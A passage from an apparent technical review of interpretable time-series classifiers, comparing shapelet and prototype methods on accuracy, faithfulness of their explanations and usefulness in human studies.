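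Neither of the 2023 leaders was in the comparison, so INSHAPE's readability may still come with some loss of accuracy. The UCR results also can't be compared with most published ones, because the researchers trained on 60 per cent of each dataset instead of using the archive's fixed split. For Gun/NoGun that means 120 training recordings instead of 50. They tuned INSHAPE over nine combinations of settings but ran the rival methods with their developers' settings, which may have favoured INSHAPE. Learned shapelets came last on the UCR datasets in this comparison, although Hou and colleagues had found them the most accurate of nine methods.

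Reported accuracy depends heavily on who runs the experiment. Wen and colleagues list ShapeConv at 74.3 per cent on the UEA datasets, nearly eight points above the figure in the table. They took their figure from the paper that introduced the method, whereas the INSHAPE team reran the code. An accuracy loss of two or three points is hard to detect when results for the same method can differ by nearly eight points between papers.

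*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) also supports Rudin's view. It modifies existing deep networks to highlight the parts of a series that led to the label, and reports no loss of accuracy on 85 UCR datasets. The modified networks do not give the user a similar case for comparison.

### What "no significant difference" means

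Małkus and colleagues compared ProtoTSNet with seven other methods on the 30 UEA datasets. On DuckDuckGeese, a set of sound recordings, ProtoTSNet was the most accurate with 68.8 per cent and got rank 1. ROCKET, an earlier relative of MultiROCKET, got rank 2 with 52.0 per cent. LITEMVTime, a deep network, needed more computing resources than the researchers allowed, so it got rank 8. Over all datasets the average ranks were:

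| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | Black box | 2.73 |
| LITEMVTime | Black box with post hoc explanation | 3.03 |
| ProtoTSNet | Prototypical parts | 3.90 |
| TapNet | Prototypes without explanations | 4.33 |
| Shapelet transform | Random shapelets and an ensemble of trees | 4.43 |
| PETSC | Frequent patterns of letters | 5.30 |
| MTEX-CNN | Black box with post hoc explanation | 5.73 |
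| XCM | Black box with post hoc explanation | 6.00 |

The researchers then applied the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods significantly different only if their average ranks differ by at least

q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

Here *k* is the number of methods, *N* is the number of datasets, and *q* is a value from a statistical table, about 3.03 for eight methods at the usual 5 per cent level. The formula gives 1.92. ProtoTSNet and ROCKET are 1.17 apart, so the difference is not significant.

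This means only that the test cannot rule out chance, not that the two methods are equally accurate. The test requires a wide gap because it guards against false alarms across all 28 pairs of methods at once. But in a direct comparison on the 26 datasets where both methods finished, ROCKET was more accurate on 19, ProtoTSNet on 6, and they tied on one. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

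ROCKET's median lead on these 26 datasets was about three percentage points, but it varied widely. On EigenWorms, a dataset of recordings of moving worms, ProtoTSNet reached 38.9 per cent accuracy and ROCKET 90.8. Middlehurst and colleagues warn that diagrams of average ranks hide the size of such differences, and replaced the Nemenyi test with pairwise tests.

Ranking unfinished runs last also affects the comparison. ROCKET failed to finish on four datasets, so its average rank understates its accuracy on the others. The shapelet transform failed to finish on five, and on the other 25 it beat ProtoTSNet 13 times, lost 11 times and tied once. Małkus and colleagues call ProtoTSNet the best of the methods with built-in explanations. That is reasonable for users with limited computing resources, but the shapelet transform was about as accurate on those 25 datasets.

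### The same network with and without prototypes

The cleanest evidence on prototypes comes from ProSeNet. In 2019 its designers compared it with recurrent networks that had the same kind of encoder and an ordinary output layer, so the prototypes are the main difference between the columns:

| Task | ProSeNet | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 95.5% | 95.7% |
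| Restaurant reviews, one to five stars | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| Proteins, 100 families | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Heartbeats, five groups | 97.7% | 98.0% |

The gap on the reviews is no larger than the usual variation between random splits of the data. On the proteins, ProSeNet's error rate was 3.0 per cent rather than 2.6, which is a small absolute difference but means about 15 per cent more errors. These results agree with what Rudin reports for images. However, they come from small recurrent networks, and the gap might be wider against a black box with a stronger encoder.

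In the heartbeat results, precision and recall changed more than accuracy did. Precision is the share of beats assigned to a group that belong to it, and recall is the share of a group's beats that the model finds. Averaged over the five groups, ProSeNet's precision was 85.0 per cent, against 90.0 for the recurrent network, while its recall was 92.6 per cent, against 89.3. ProSeNet missed fewer beats but raised more false alarms. A cardiologist who screens long recordings and checks every alarm might prefer that, but someone who acts on the labels without checking probably would not.

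### Simplifying one model

ProSeNet's accuracy rose steeply as its designers added prototypes, then flattened after about 100 for the proteins and 40 for the reviews. The proteins belong to 100 families, so the model needed roughly one prototype per family. The designers suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until accuracy barely improves.

Some steps that make ProSeNet easier to read do not measurably reduce its accuracy. Shortening the prototypes from an average of 20.1 words to 15.1 for reviews, and from 274.5 letters to 130.7 for proteins, did not significantly change accuracy. The diversity term, which keeps prototypes from duplicating one another, improved accuracy on the proteins for every number of prototypes tested.

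ProtoTSNet did lose accuracy on Libras, the dataset of hand signs. It classified 90.1 per cent of the recordings correctly with ten prototypes per class and 88.3 per cent with two. Małkus and colleagues then raised the penalty on negative weights, and accuracy fell to 85.6 per cent at three times the original penalty and 85.2 per cent at ten times.

The simplified model misclassifies about nine more of the 180 test recordings than the model that scored 90.1 per cent. In return, the user has 30 prototypes to look through instead of 150, and almost no negative evidence to weigh. Most of the accuracy lost to the penalty was lost at its first increase, so a user who accepts that increase might as well remove the rest of the negative weights.

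Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with SBM and averaged the results over the 30 UEA datasets. SBM multiplies a score for the presence of each shapelet by a weight. A penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so fewer shapelets have large weights and a person has fewer to consider.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Weights larger than 0.1 | Weights larger than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 48.7% | 12.1% |
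| 1 | 72.6% | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The first halving of the weights does not reduce accuracy, as Rudin would expect, and accuracy falls only when the penalty gets severe. Accuracy fell much more when Wen and colleagues forced shapelets to match real segments more closely by making the presence score fall off more steeply with distance. It stayed at about 72 per cent when they doubled the steepness, but fell to 58.6 per cent at five times the original value.

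### Sending difficult inputs to a black box

If a readable model is adequate for most inputs, a program could use a black box only for the rest. Wen and colleagues built such a combination, InterpGN, from SBM and an ordinary deep network. The program first computes how strongly each shapelet is present:

presence = the maximum over all windows of e^(−(εd)²)

This is ProSeNet's similarity score applied to shapelets, with *d* as the distance between the shapelet and the window and ε as the steepness. SBM adds up the weighted scores for each class, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities r₁ to r_C for the *C* classes. The program then measures how decided SBM is:

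gating value = (C × (r₁² + … + r_C²) − 1) / (C − 1)

The value is 0 if all classes are equally likely and 1 if SBM is certain. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.64, while 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.04. The final total for each class is

gating value × SBM's total + (1 − gating value) × the black box's total

The black box can determine the label even when SBM is fairly confident in a different one. Suppose SBM's totals are 2.2 for "normal" and 0 for "infarction", which makes "normal" 90 per cent likely. If the black box's totals are 0 and 6, the mixture is 1.41 for "normal" and 2.16 for "infarction". The label is then "infarction", although the matching shapelets support "normal".

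To prevent this, the user can set a threshold. When the gating value exceeds it, the program ignores the black box, and SBM's shapelets alone determine the label. In the main experiments, Wen and colleagues set the threshold to 1, which the gating value can never exceed, so the black box could influence every label. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced average accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, so 0.5 seems the better choice for anyone who wants to read the explanations.

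| UEA data | SBM alone | Black box alone | InterpGN | Average gating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 datasets | 72.6% | 74.6% | 76.0% | 0.44 |
| SpokenArabicDigits | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.96 |
| FaceDetection | 65.7% | 58.4% | 65.9% | 0.71 |
| Handwriting | 35.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 0.02 |
| EthanolConcentration | 30.1% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 0.01 |

SBM was two points less accurate than the black box on average, but there were large differences in both directions on individual datasets. SBM was more accurate on 12 of the 30 datasets, the black box on 17, and they tied on one. On FaceDetection, a set of brain recordings, SBM was both more accurate and more readable. On Handwriting, SBM was much less accurate.

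Mixing the interpretable model with the black box usually improves accuracy but can also reduce it. On DuckDuckGeese, the black box alone reached 66.8 per cent accuracy, while InterpGN reached only 48.0. A low gating value also doesn't mean that the black box will classify correctly. On EthanolConcentration, which has four classes, both models did little better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 3,000 patients died in hospital, as half of them did. SBM was right for 65.8 per cent of patients, the black box for 69.3 per cent and InterpGN for 70.3 per cent. InterpGN had higher precision than SBM (78.4 per cent against 65.9) but lower recall (56.9 per cent against 65.7). As with ProSeNet's heartbeats, the kind of error changed more than the accuracy did.

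When the gating value is low, the program can still list the shapelets that matched, but they had little influence on the label. A display should always show the gating value beside the shapelets to warn the user that the answer came mostly from the black box, without a reason. On one dataset, these inputs mostly lay on the borders between classes, where a doctor is most likely to want a reason. An input that resembles no shapelet also gets a gating value near 0, so its label comes from the black box alone.

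### When there are too many shapelets to read

SBM learns ten shapelets for each of six lengths in every channel, which gives 180 for a gesture recording with three channels and 80,700 for DuckDuckGeese, which has 1,345 channels. Wen and colleagues kept the number per length small because more shapelets would make the model harder to understand, and they prefer to leave complex datasets to the black box. The random dilated shapelets of Guillaume and colleagues produce 30,000 numbers for every series. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

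Displaying only the most important shapelets doesn't help if the classifier needs the others, as *INSHAPE* showed for LTS, ShapeNet and SBM by restricting them to their top three. Highlighting all their shapelets would cover between 89 and 99 per cent of the average UCR series. A classifier with thousands of shapelets can be accurate, and each shapelet may be clear, but nobody can follow how they combine into a label.

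A model's size affects its readability less than the number of cases that influence each decision. Rudin notes that a large model built from logical rules can still give short explanations, since only a few rules apply to each input. ProSeNet used 200 prototypes for the proteins, but those far from the input score almost 0, so a display can leave them out without distorting the sum. If a linear classifier uses distances instead, the display can't leave out poor matches, because they have the largest values.

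Rudin proposes requiring organisations that sell black boxes for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. Shapelet methods need a similar disclosure. If the display shows three shapelets, its makers should retrain the classifier with only three and report its accuracy beside the full model's.

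## Whether the explanation matches the computation

A short and accurate list of shapelets can still misrepresent how the model reached its label. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. An explanation is fully faithful if a reader can use it to reach the label by the same steps as the model.

In a shapelet tree that compares recorded values, the explanation nearly matches the computation. Ye and Keogh's tree for leaves tests only whether any segment of the new outline lies within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet. If the closest segment is at 3.2, a display can show the shapelet, the segment and both numbers, which are all the program used to choose the label. A botanist could repeat the calculation by hand, and would know that the label would change if a different stem angle pushed the distance past 5.1. Many later methods add steps between the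 picture shown and the number computed.

### Hidden steps

Normalisation is the most common hidden step. Middlehurst and colleagues define the shapelet distance as a distance between z-normalised segments. *Ensembles of Randomized Time Series Shapelets Provide Improved Accuracy* (2017) explains that ignoring differences in size and level improves accuracy. If the display then draws the recording in its original units, the reader is not comparing the same curves as the program.

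Plotting the original curves can mislead readers when the program compares z-normalised ones. *NP-Free* (2023), a method for representing series without normalisation, gives an example from GunPointAgeSpan, a dataset of hand movements. One series clearly differs from two others in its original values, but all three look alike after z-normalisation. A reader who saw the original curves would wonder why the program matched them. Conversely, (5.00, 5.01, 5.00) and (5.00, 4.99, 5.00) nearly overlap in a plot, but after normalisation they are mirror images, at the greatest distance two segments can have. Drawing the normalised curves beside the original ones would solve both problems.

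Some classifiers transform the whole series before analyzing segments. Małkus and colleagues describe one, r-STSF, that computes statistics of segments in several versions of a series, including its frequency spectrum and its rate of change. A segment of a frequency spectrum does not correspond to any stretch of the recording, because the strength of each frequency depends on every time step. A display can show the spectrum, but a cardiologist who reads waves and intervals may be unable to judge the match.

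Large ensembles make it hard to see how the distances lead to the label. The shapelet transform in Małkus and colleagues' comparison passes its distances to a rotation forest, a set of many trees that each work on mixtures of the distances. The program computed every distance that a display might show, but a reader cannot trace any of them to the label.

### Embeddings that agree for unknown reasons

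A prototype network's explanation shows two recordings and a score, but the score compares two embeddings that the reader never sees. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* describes the transparency of its prototypes as intrinsic to the model, but acknowledges that feature extraction "remains implicit".

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) explain in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a reader has to assume the network scores two parts of an image as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this assumption on ProtoPNet, which compares parts of bird photographs.

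In the first experiment, they took a photograph that the network had labelled correctly and matched sensibly to a prototype, such as a bird's head to another head. They then calculated a change to the photograph that would move the match elsewhere, without altering any brightness value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People cannot see such a change. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species.

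To see how often this works, they tried the five best-matching prototypes of each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph if the match moved for at least one of them. They repeated the test on networks that they had trained on deliberately altered photographs to make them more robust:

| Encoder | Match moved, normal training | Match moved, robust training | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, robust training |
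|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

Robust training made the explanations harder to manipulate but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Someone with access to the network has to calculate the changes that manipulate an explanation, so the experiment matters most where somebody might want to disguise the reasons for a label.

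In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half of the 200 species with JPEG, which leaves faint traces. The ResNet-18 network classified 80.2 per cent of test photographs correctly when they were compressed in the same way, but only 44.8 per cent when they were uncompressed. The similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed photographs looked the same to a person. The network had used the traces to recognise species, but no reader could have learned this from its explanations, which showed only birds resembling other birds.

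When the researchers randomly compressed photographs of all species during training, the network reached about 75 per cent on both kinds of test photograph. The scores varied less, but the problem did not disappear.

Explanations of heartbeat classifications could fail in the same way. If a hospital recorded most of its infarction patients with one device, and that device added a faint ripple to the signal, an encoder could learn to match beats by the ripple. The display would show two abnormal beats side by side, and a cardiologist would attribute the match to the shape of the heartbeat's waves.

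### Tests on sequences

A highlight in a sensible place doesn't show that the model used that region to choose its label. On outlines of finger bones, *ShapeX* highlights the growth plate, the region that determines how mature a bone is. This agreement with medical knowledge is encouraging, but a black box could still have based its label on something else. To test this, researchers have to change something and see whether the label changes accordingly.

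In *P2ExNet*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) tested a network that uses prototypical parts to classify time series. They replaced segments of each test series with the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and counted how often the label stayed the same, then repeated the test with prototypes of another class. The table shows five of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Replaced by the predicted class | Label kept | Replaced by another class | Label kept |
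|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 51% of the data | 99.9% | 45% of the data | 23.1% |
| PenDigits (handwriting) | 69% | 99.3% | 69% | 8.8% |
| Anomaly (artificial faults) | 72% | 87.4% | 67% | 19.5% |
| Adiac (outlines of algae) | 35% | 86.0% | 70% | 9.1% |
| 50words (outlines of words) | 36% | 93.0% | 53% | 62.5% |

On the first three datasets, both swaps replaced about the same amount of data, so the difference must come from the prototypes. On Adiac, the second swap replaced twice as much as the first, and some labels may have changed for that reason alone. Mercier and colleagues also note that an inserted prototype can leave a jump at its edge, which can change the label on sensitive datasets.

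On 50words, most of the network's labels did not change even when prototypes of another class covered more than half of the series. The network must have based much of its classification on the rest of the series, which an explanation limited to the best-matching parts would leave out.

Mercier and colleagues also measured the gap between each prototype and the training segment that represents it in the display. On recordings of handwritten letters, the gap was 0.01 when they trained the network with a decoder and 0.59 without one. The decoder widened the gap on three of the eight datasets, while projection would close it on all of them.

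*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) reports two tests on film reviews. In the first, removing the decisive words from a review changed the class probabilities significantly. The same would happen with any good classifier, so this test reveals little about the prototypes. The second test is more specific because it removes each review's top prototype from the model and measures how much accuracy falls.

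These experiments show that prototypes influence the labels, but not which property of a prototype the encoder responds to, because swapping in a segment changes the shape, level and noise together.

### One explanation for opposite labels

Even when the encoder matches cases for good reasons, a display may show too few of those cases. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a network with five prototypical parts distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. Like ProtoPNet, the network takes the best match for each prototype and adds up the weighted scores for each species.

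| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph 1 | Score, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

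In photograph 1, the emperor's total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal's is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the label is "royal". In photograph 2, only the first two scores differ, and they raise the emperor's total to 137, so the label is "emperor". The best match in both photographs is the royal's beak, with a score of 8, so a display that shows only the best match would give the same explanation for two different labels.

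Soria and colleagues' remedy is to extend the explanation until it guarantees the label. They call the result an abductive latent explanation. "Abductive" here means that the listed facts are sufficient for the label, and "latent" means that these facts concern embeddings rather than pixels. The simplest version works as follows:

1. List the prototype with the highest score.
2. Assume the worst about the prototypes not on the list. Those that favour a rival class could score as high as the lowest score on the list, and those that favour the predicted class could score 0.
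3. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, add the next-highest prototype and repeat the check.

For photograph 1, the list starts with the royal's beak at 8. In the worst case, the three prototypes that favour the emperor also score 8 and the royal's crest scores 0. The totals would then be 216 for emperor and 120 for royal, so one prototype is not enough to guarantee the label. The next prototype is the emperor's neck patch at 3, after which no unlisted prototype can score above 3. The worst case becomes 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, which guarantees the royal label. Photograph 2 no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch scores 7.

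The guarantee depends only on the scores, so the list includes the neck patch even though it counts against the label. Its low score limits all the others.

### The length of a guaranteed explanation

Two prototypes are enough for the penguins, but real networks need far more. Soria and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many the list needed on average:

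| Dataset | Classes | All labels | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 200 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the average was above ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations in the original ProtoPNet style are misleading for these networks, and that the guaranteed ones are too long for people to read.

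A second version lists comparisons between single image regions and single prototypes, and uses geometry to avoid some of them. If a region lies at distance 1 from prototype A, and A lies at distance 5 from prototype B, the region must lie between 4 and 6 from B. The program then removes every comparison not needed for the guarantee. This left an average of 8.7 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 10,653 on the birds. For wrongly labelled birds, it left all 98,000 possible comparisons.

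These figures probably overstate what a reader needs, because the check allows any combination of scores within the limits, including ones that no photograph would produce, such as a bird with the beaks of two species. Soria and colleagues also suggest that an unusually long list could be a reason to doubt the label, since lists were longer for wrong labels on every dataset where the sample contained any.

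They leave data other than images to future work, but the check is easy to apply to a weighted sum over whole sequences. In ProSeNet's restaurant review, two prototypes with scores of 0.69 and 0.30 added 1.78 points to "negative". Suppose these were the two highest scores, so that no hidden prototype scored above 0.30, and that the two visible prototypes add nothing to "positive". The hidden prototypes then cannot change the label if their weights for "positive" add up to 5.9 or less, because 0.30 × 5.9 = 1.77. A display could do this calculation for every review and show whether the two prototypes are enough to determine the label.

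### Complete by design

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) appear to hold the opposite view in *From Confusion to Clarity*. They argue that the explanation in a prototype model is equivalent to the model itself. They therefore consider completeness guaranteed by design and leave it out of ProtoScore, their set of automatic measures for prototype explanations.

Both views can be right because they concern different amounts of information. The full table for the penguins, with five scores and ten weights, reproduces the totals of 47 and 115 exactly and gives different explanations for the two photographs. A display that shows only one line of the table gives an incomplete explanation.

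How much a display can safely leave out depends on how the model assigns a label. If it copies the class of the nearest prototype, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, that prototype and its distance determine the label. Monke and colleagues assume this rule when they measure confidence. ProSeNet and ProtoTSNet instead add up weighted scores, so several moderate matches can outweigh the best one.

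Even the full table covers only the computation from the embeddings onwards. It gives the royal's beak a score of 8 but does not explain why the encoder produced that score. Hoffmann and colleagues found the compression traces in this encoding step.

### Scores for heartbeat prototypes

Monke and colleagues used ProtoScore to compare two methods on the heartbeats of ECG200. The network of Gee and colleagues classifies by distances to its prototypes. The model-agnostic method trains an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the beats, groups the embeddings, and takes the centres of the groups as prototypes. Monke and colleagues trained five versions of each, with four prototypes per version. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

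| Measure | What a score of 1 means | Model-agnostic method | Gee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every beat gets the same label as its prototype | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | Training again gives the same prototypes | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Continuity | A little noise leaves the nearest prototype unchanged | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Average of all nine measures | | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

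To measure consistency, the researchers train more models in the same way, decode their prototypes into heartbeats, and pass these through the encoder of the model under test. They then calculate

consistency = e^(−average distance between corresponding prototypes)

A score of 0.60 means an average distance of 0.51, and a score of 0.28 means 1.27, so retraining moved the prototypes noticeably. These numbers are hard to compare between models, though, because they depend on the scale of the embeddings. If an encoder halved all its outputs, the distances would also halve, and a score of 0.28 would rise to 0.53 without any change in the heartbeats shown. Gee and colleagues' network also uses embeddings of 4 numbers, compared with 20 in the other method, which may partly explain its higher consistency.

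An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If two networks reach the same labels through different prototypes, faithful explanations of them must differ. Rudin's point that many different models can fit the same data equally well makes this situation likely. Monke and colleagues, however, argue that two models with the same outputs should give the same explanations, whatever their internal differences. Low consistency does mean that a cardiologist who studies the four prototypes learns about one trained network, and should not treat them as the four typical patterns of the disease.

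The correctness scores also need care, because the perfect scores of 1.00 come from the three versions of Gee and colleagues' network with the least training. Two of them were trained on only one pass through the data, and their classification losses of 0.64 and 0.75 are close to the 0.69 that comes from guessing between two classes. A network that gave every beat the same label would also score 1.00, because each beat would automatically get the same label as its prototype. Monke and colleagues warn that ProtoScore is hard to interpret for models with too little training.

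On FordA and FordB, two engine-noise datasets with two classes each, both methods had correctness scores between 0.36 and 0.58, about chance level. The program computes this score by decoding each prototype into a signal and having the model classify it. Engine noise is hard to reconstruct, and the reconstruction error for Gee and colleagues' network was about 1.0, compared with 0.3 for its best versions on heartbeats. A reader would therefore see a curve that the network might put in the other class.

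The average of the nine measures doesn't measure faithfulness. The model-agnostic method has the higher average on ECG200, but it uses a separately trained classifier that never computes a distance to the prototypes. Its explanations are post hoc, and the argument that they are "equivalent to the model" does not apply.

### The best match and the true class

Małkus and colleagues made a more direct check on Libras, a dataset of hand signs, by counting how often ProtoTSNet's best match belonged to the true class. It did so in 90 per cent of recordings for the median sign, but in only 8 per cent for sign 2. Of the other 14 signs, only sign 7 was below 75 per cent, at 40. Each figure is an average over five training runs, so one unlucky run does not explain the low ones. The low figures also hardly changed when the researchers varied the penalty on negative weights.

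The median does not show how often this happens. The mean of the 15 figures is 81 per cent and the classes are equally large, so the best match showed a different sign in about one recording out of five.

Some signs had two nearly identical prototypes and others had two distinct ones, and this variety reappeared when the researchers retrained the network. They suggest that experts can learn from it, for instance by noticing stable patterns.

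Their measure compares the best match with the true class, which mixes two problems. If the network labels a recording of sign 2 as sign 5 and shows a prototype of sign 5, the explanation fits the wrong label. If the network correctly answers "sign 2" but shows a prototype of sign 5, the explanation misleads the reader. The overall accuracy of 85.6 per cent does not show which problem affected sign 2, because the network could mislabel every recording of that sign and still reach this figure. Comparing the best match with the predicted class would separate the two problems. This comparison needs no true label, so a program could make it for each new recording and show more prototypes when the two disagree.

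## Whether people can use the explanations

Showing more prototypes helps only if people can make sense of them. Researchers have tested this in three ways. In an agreement test, people judge which cases are alike, and researchers compare their judgements with the model's. In a forward simulation test, people study an explanation and then predict the model's label. In a decision test, people do a real task, such as diagnosing heartbeats, with and without the explanation, and researchers count their mistakes.

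Success in one test does not guarantee success in another. A cardiologist may agree that two beats are alike and still not know which label the model will give a third. Someone who can predict every label the model gives, including the wrong ones, will make wrong diagnoses if they follow those.

### Agreeing on which reviews are alike

Ming, Qu and colleagues ran an agreement test on ProSeNet, their network that labels restaurant reviews by similarity to prototypes. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, they recruited participants without training in machine learning. Each question showed a review and three of the model's 80 prototypes. One had the highest similarity score, and the other two were picked at random. Participants chose the prototype closest in sentiment to the review, or "None of the above".

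The researchers used four questionnaires with 70 questions in total, and 20 people took each questionnaire. They discarded the answers of people who failed more than one of three check questions, and took the most popular answer to each question as the correct one. They then discarded the answers of anyone who matched these less than half the time. This left about 12.5 valid answers per question.

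The model's choice matched the most popular answer on 61.8 per cent of the questions, and the participants' own choices matched it 66.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then examined every prototype the participants had rejected. They deleted a prototype if the reviews nearest to it expressed mixed sentiments. If the reviews agreed but the prototype represented them poorly, they replaced it with one of those reviews. They changed 13 prototypes and deleted 5, relying on their own judgement, and trained the model further. In a second round of questions, the model matched the most popular answer 68.2 per cent of the time and the participants matched it 69.8 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on the test reviews hardly changed.

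The improvement is about four questions, which is few enough to be chance. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the model, because each participant's vote helped decide the correct answer, making the human figures too high to serve as a benchmark. If twelve people chose among three options at random, each would match the most popular option about 48 per cent of the time, whereas a model without a vote would match it 33 per cent of the time. Removing the people below 50 per cent raised the human figures further.

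Some of the disagreements may also mean little. In the paper's sample question, the review praises a restaurant's food and service. One prototype does the same and another praises the food and the owner, so a reader could reasonably pick either.

The test's main limitation is that it used text. Anyone who can read a review can judge its sentiment, but few people can judge whether two proteins or two heartbeats are alike. For the heartbeats, Ming, Qu and colleagues report only that two independent cardiologists verified the prototypes.

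### Predicting the label of a curve

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, ran a forward simulation test with 65 volunteers, all students or researchers in informatics. They trained a neural network on each of three datasets of 24-hour recordings and chose three real series per class as prototypes. One group of volunteers studied only the prototypes. A second also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, an altered series with the opposite label. A third saw all of this and could also move any point of a curve on the screen and watch the label, the network's confidence and the counterfactual change.

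Each volunteer then predicted the network's label for ten new series per dataset, without looking back at the prototypes. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Volunteers studied | Household power, winter or summer | Pedestrians, weekend or weekday | Car charging, weekend or weekday | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
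| The same, with curves they could change | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The extra information did not help, but with 16 to 24 people per group and large differences between individuals, the study cannot show that it did harm. One possible reason it did not help is that people who could experiment with the curves spent no longer on the task than the other two groups, about 16 minutes. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest another. A rough rule drawn from the prototypes may be right 80 per cent of the time, but someone who experiments discovers the exceptions and may give up the rule without finding a better one.

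The rule volunteers mentioned most often was to look for a sharp dip at the beginning of the pedestrian series. They had in effect found a shapelet by eye, and every group did best on this dataset. The car-charging network classified only 57 per cent of its test series correctly, so it may have learned nothing that a person could put into words.

The study had no group without prototypes, so it does not measure how much people learned from the prototypes. The prototypes were also post hoc, so the test measured only how well people can learn to imitate a classifier from a few examples.

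### Drawings instead of curves

If people find curves hard to interpret, a system could show them pictures instead. In *PIP* (Ghods and Cook, 2022), the user first draws a small picture for each class, such as a figure climbing stairs for recordings of someone walking upstairs. The network has an encoder and prototypes, much like the network of Gee and colleagues, but its decoder learns to turn each embedding into the drawing for its class instead of the recording. After training, the decoder turns each prototype into a drawing. A prototype between "walking" and "walking upstairs" comes out as a blend of the two drawings.

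Ghods and Cook asked 35 people to work out the model's label from three kinds of display. The datasets contained movements, engine noise and spoken Arabic digits.

| Display | Correct label | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes as drawings, with similarity scores | 90% | 11.8 seconds |
| Decision tree | 79% | 58.5 seconds |
| Prototypes as curves, with similarity scores | 35% | 36.2 seconds |

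The ten clinicians among the participants did about as well as the whole group, with 90, 83 and 33 per cent. On the spoken digits, nobody found the right label from the curves.

These results show that people can read the drawings quickly, but not that they understood the model. Each drawing had a score above it, so participants only had to find the best score and name the picture below it, which is close to reading off the label. People could presumably read a class name printed under each curve just as easily. A drawing of a figure on stairs also doesn't show the sensor's signal, so a nurse cannot judge from it whether the resemblance is reasonable.

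The program computes the scores by rescaling the distances so that the nearest prototype always gets one end of the scale and the farthest gets the other. A recording unlike any prototype therefore still has a "perfect" match. The text says that a score of 1 means identical, but the printed formula gives the nearest prototype a 0, so one of them must be wrong.

Twenty-four participants chose the drawings as the most interpretable model, and 11 chose the decision tree. Ten of those 11 had a background in science or engineering. Clinicians liked the drawings because they allow a fast decision in an emergency. But when participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 for interpretability to 100 for accuracy, clinicians averaged 82, the highest of any group. The model with the drawings was less accurate, with an average error rate of 10.1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for an ordinary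 deep network.

### Rules written by a language model

In June 2026, the group in Bergen and Valencia behind the 65-person study tested whether verbal explanations make prototypes easier to use. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.1 plots of three prototypes per class and had it write short rules for telling the classes apart. People had to predict the output of MiniRocket, a classifier that doesn't use prototypes, so these explanations were again post hoc.

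The participants were 20 computer science graduate students or people with similar training. Each did one task with pedestrian data and one with the ECG200 heartbeats, and received rules for only one of the two tasks. Each task had ten new series, and participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

| | Prototypes only | Prototypes and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians: correct predictions | 79.8% | 93.0% |
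| Heartbeats: correct predictions | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Heartbeats: confidence | 2.7 | 4.1 |
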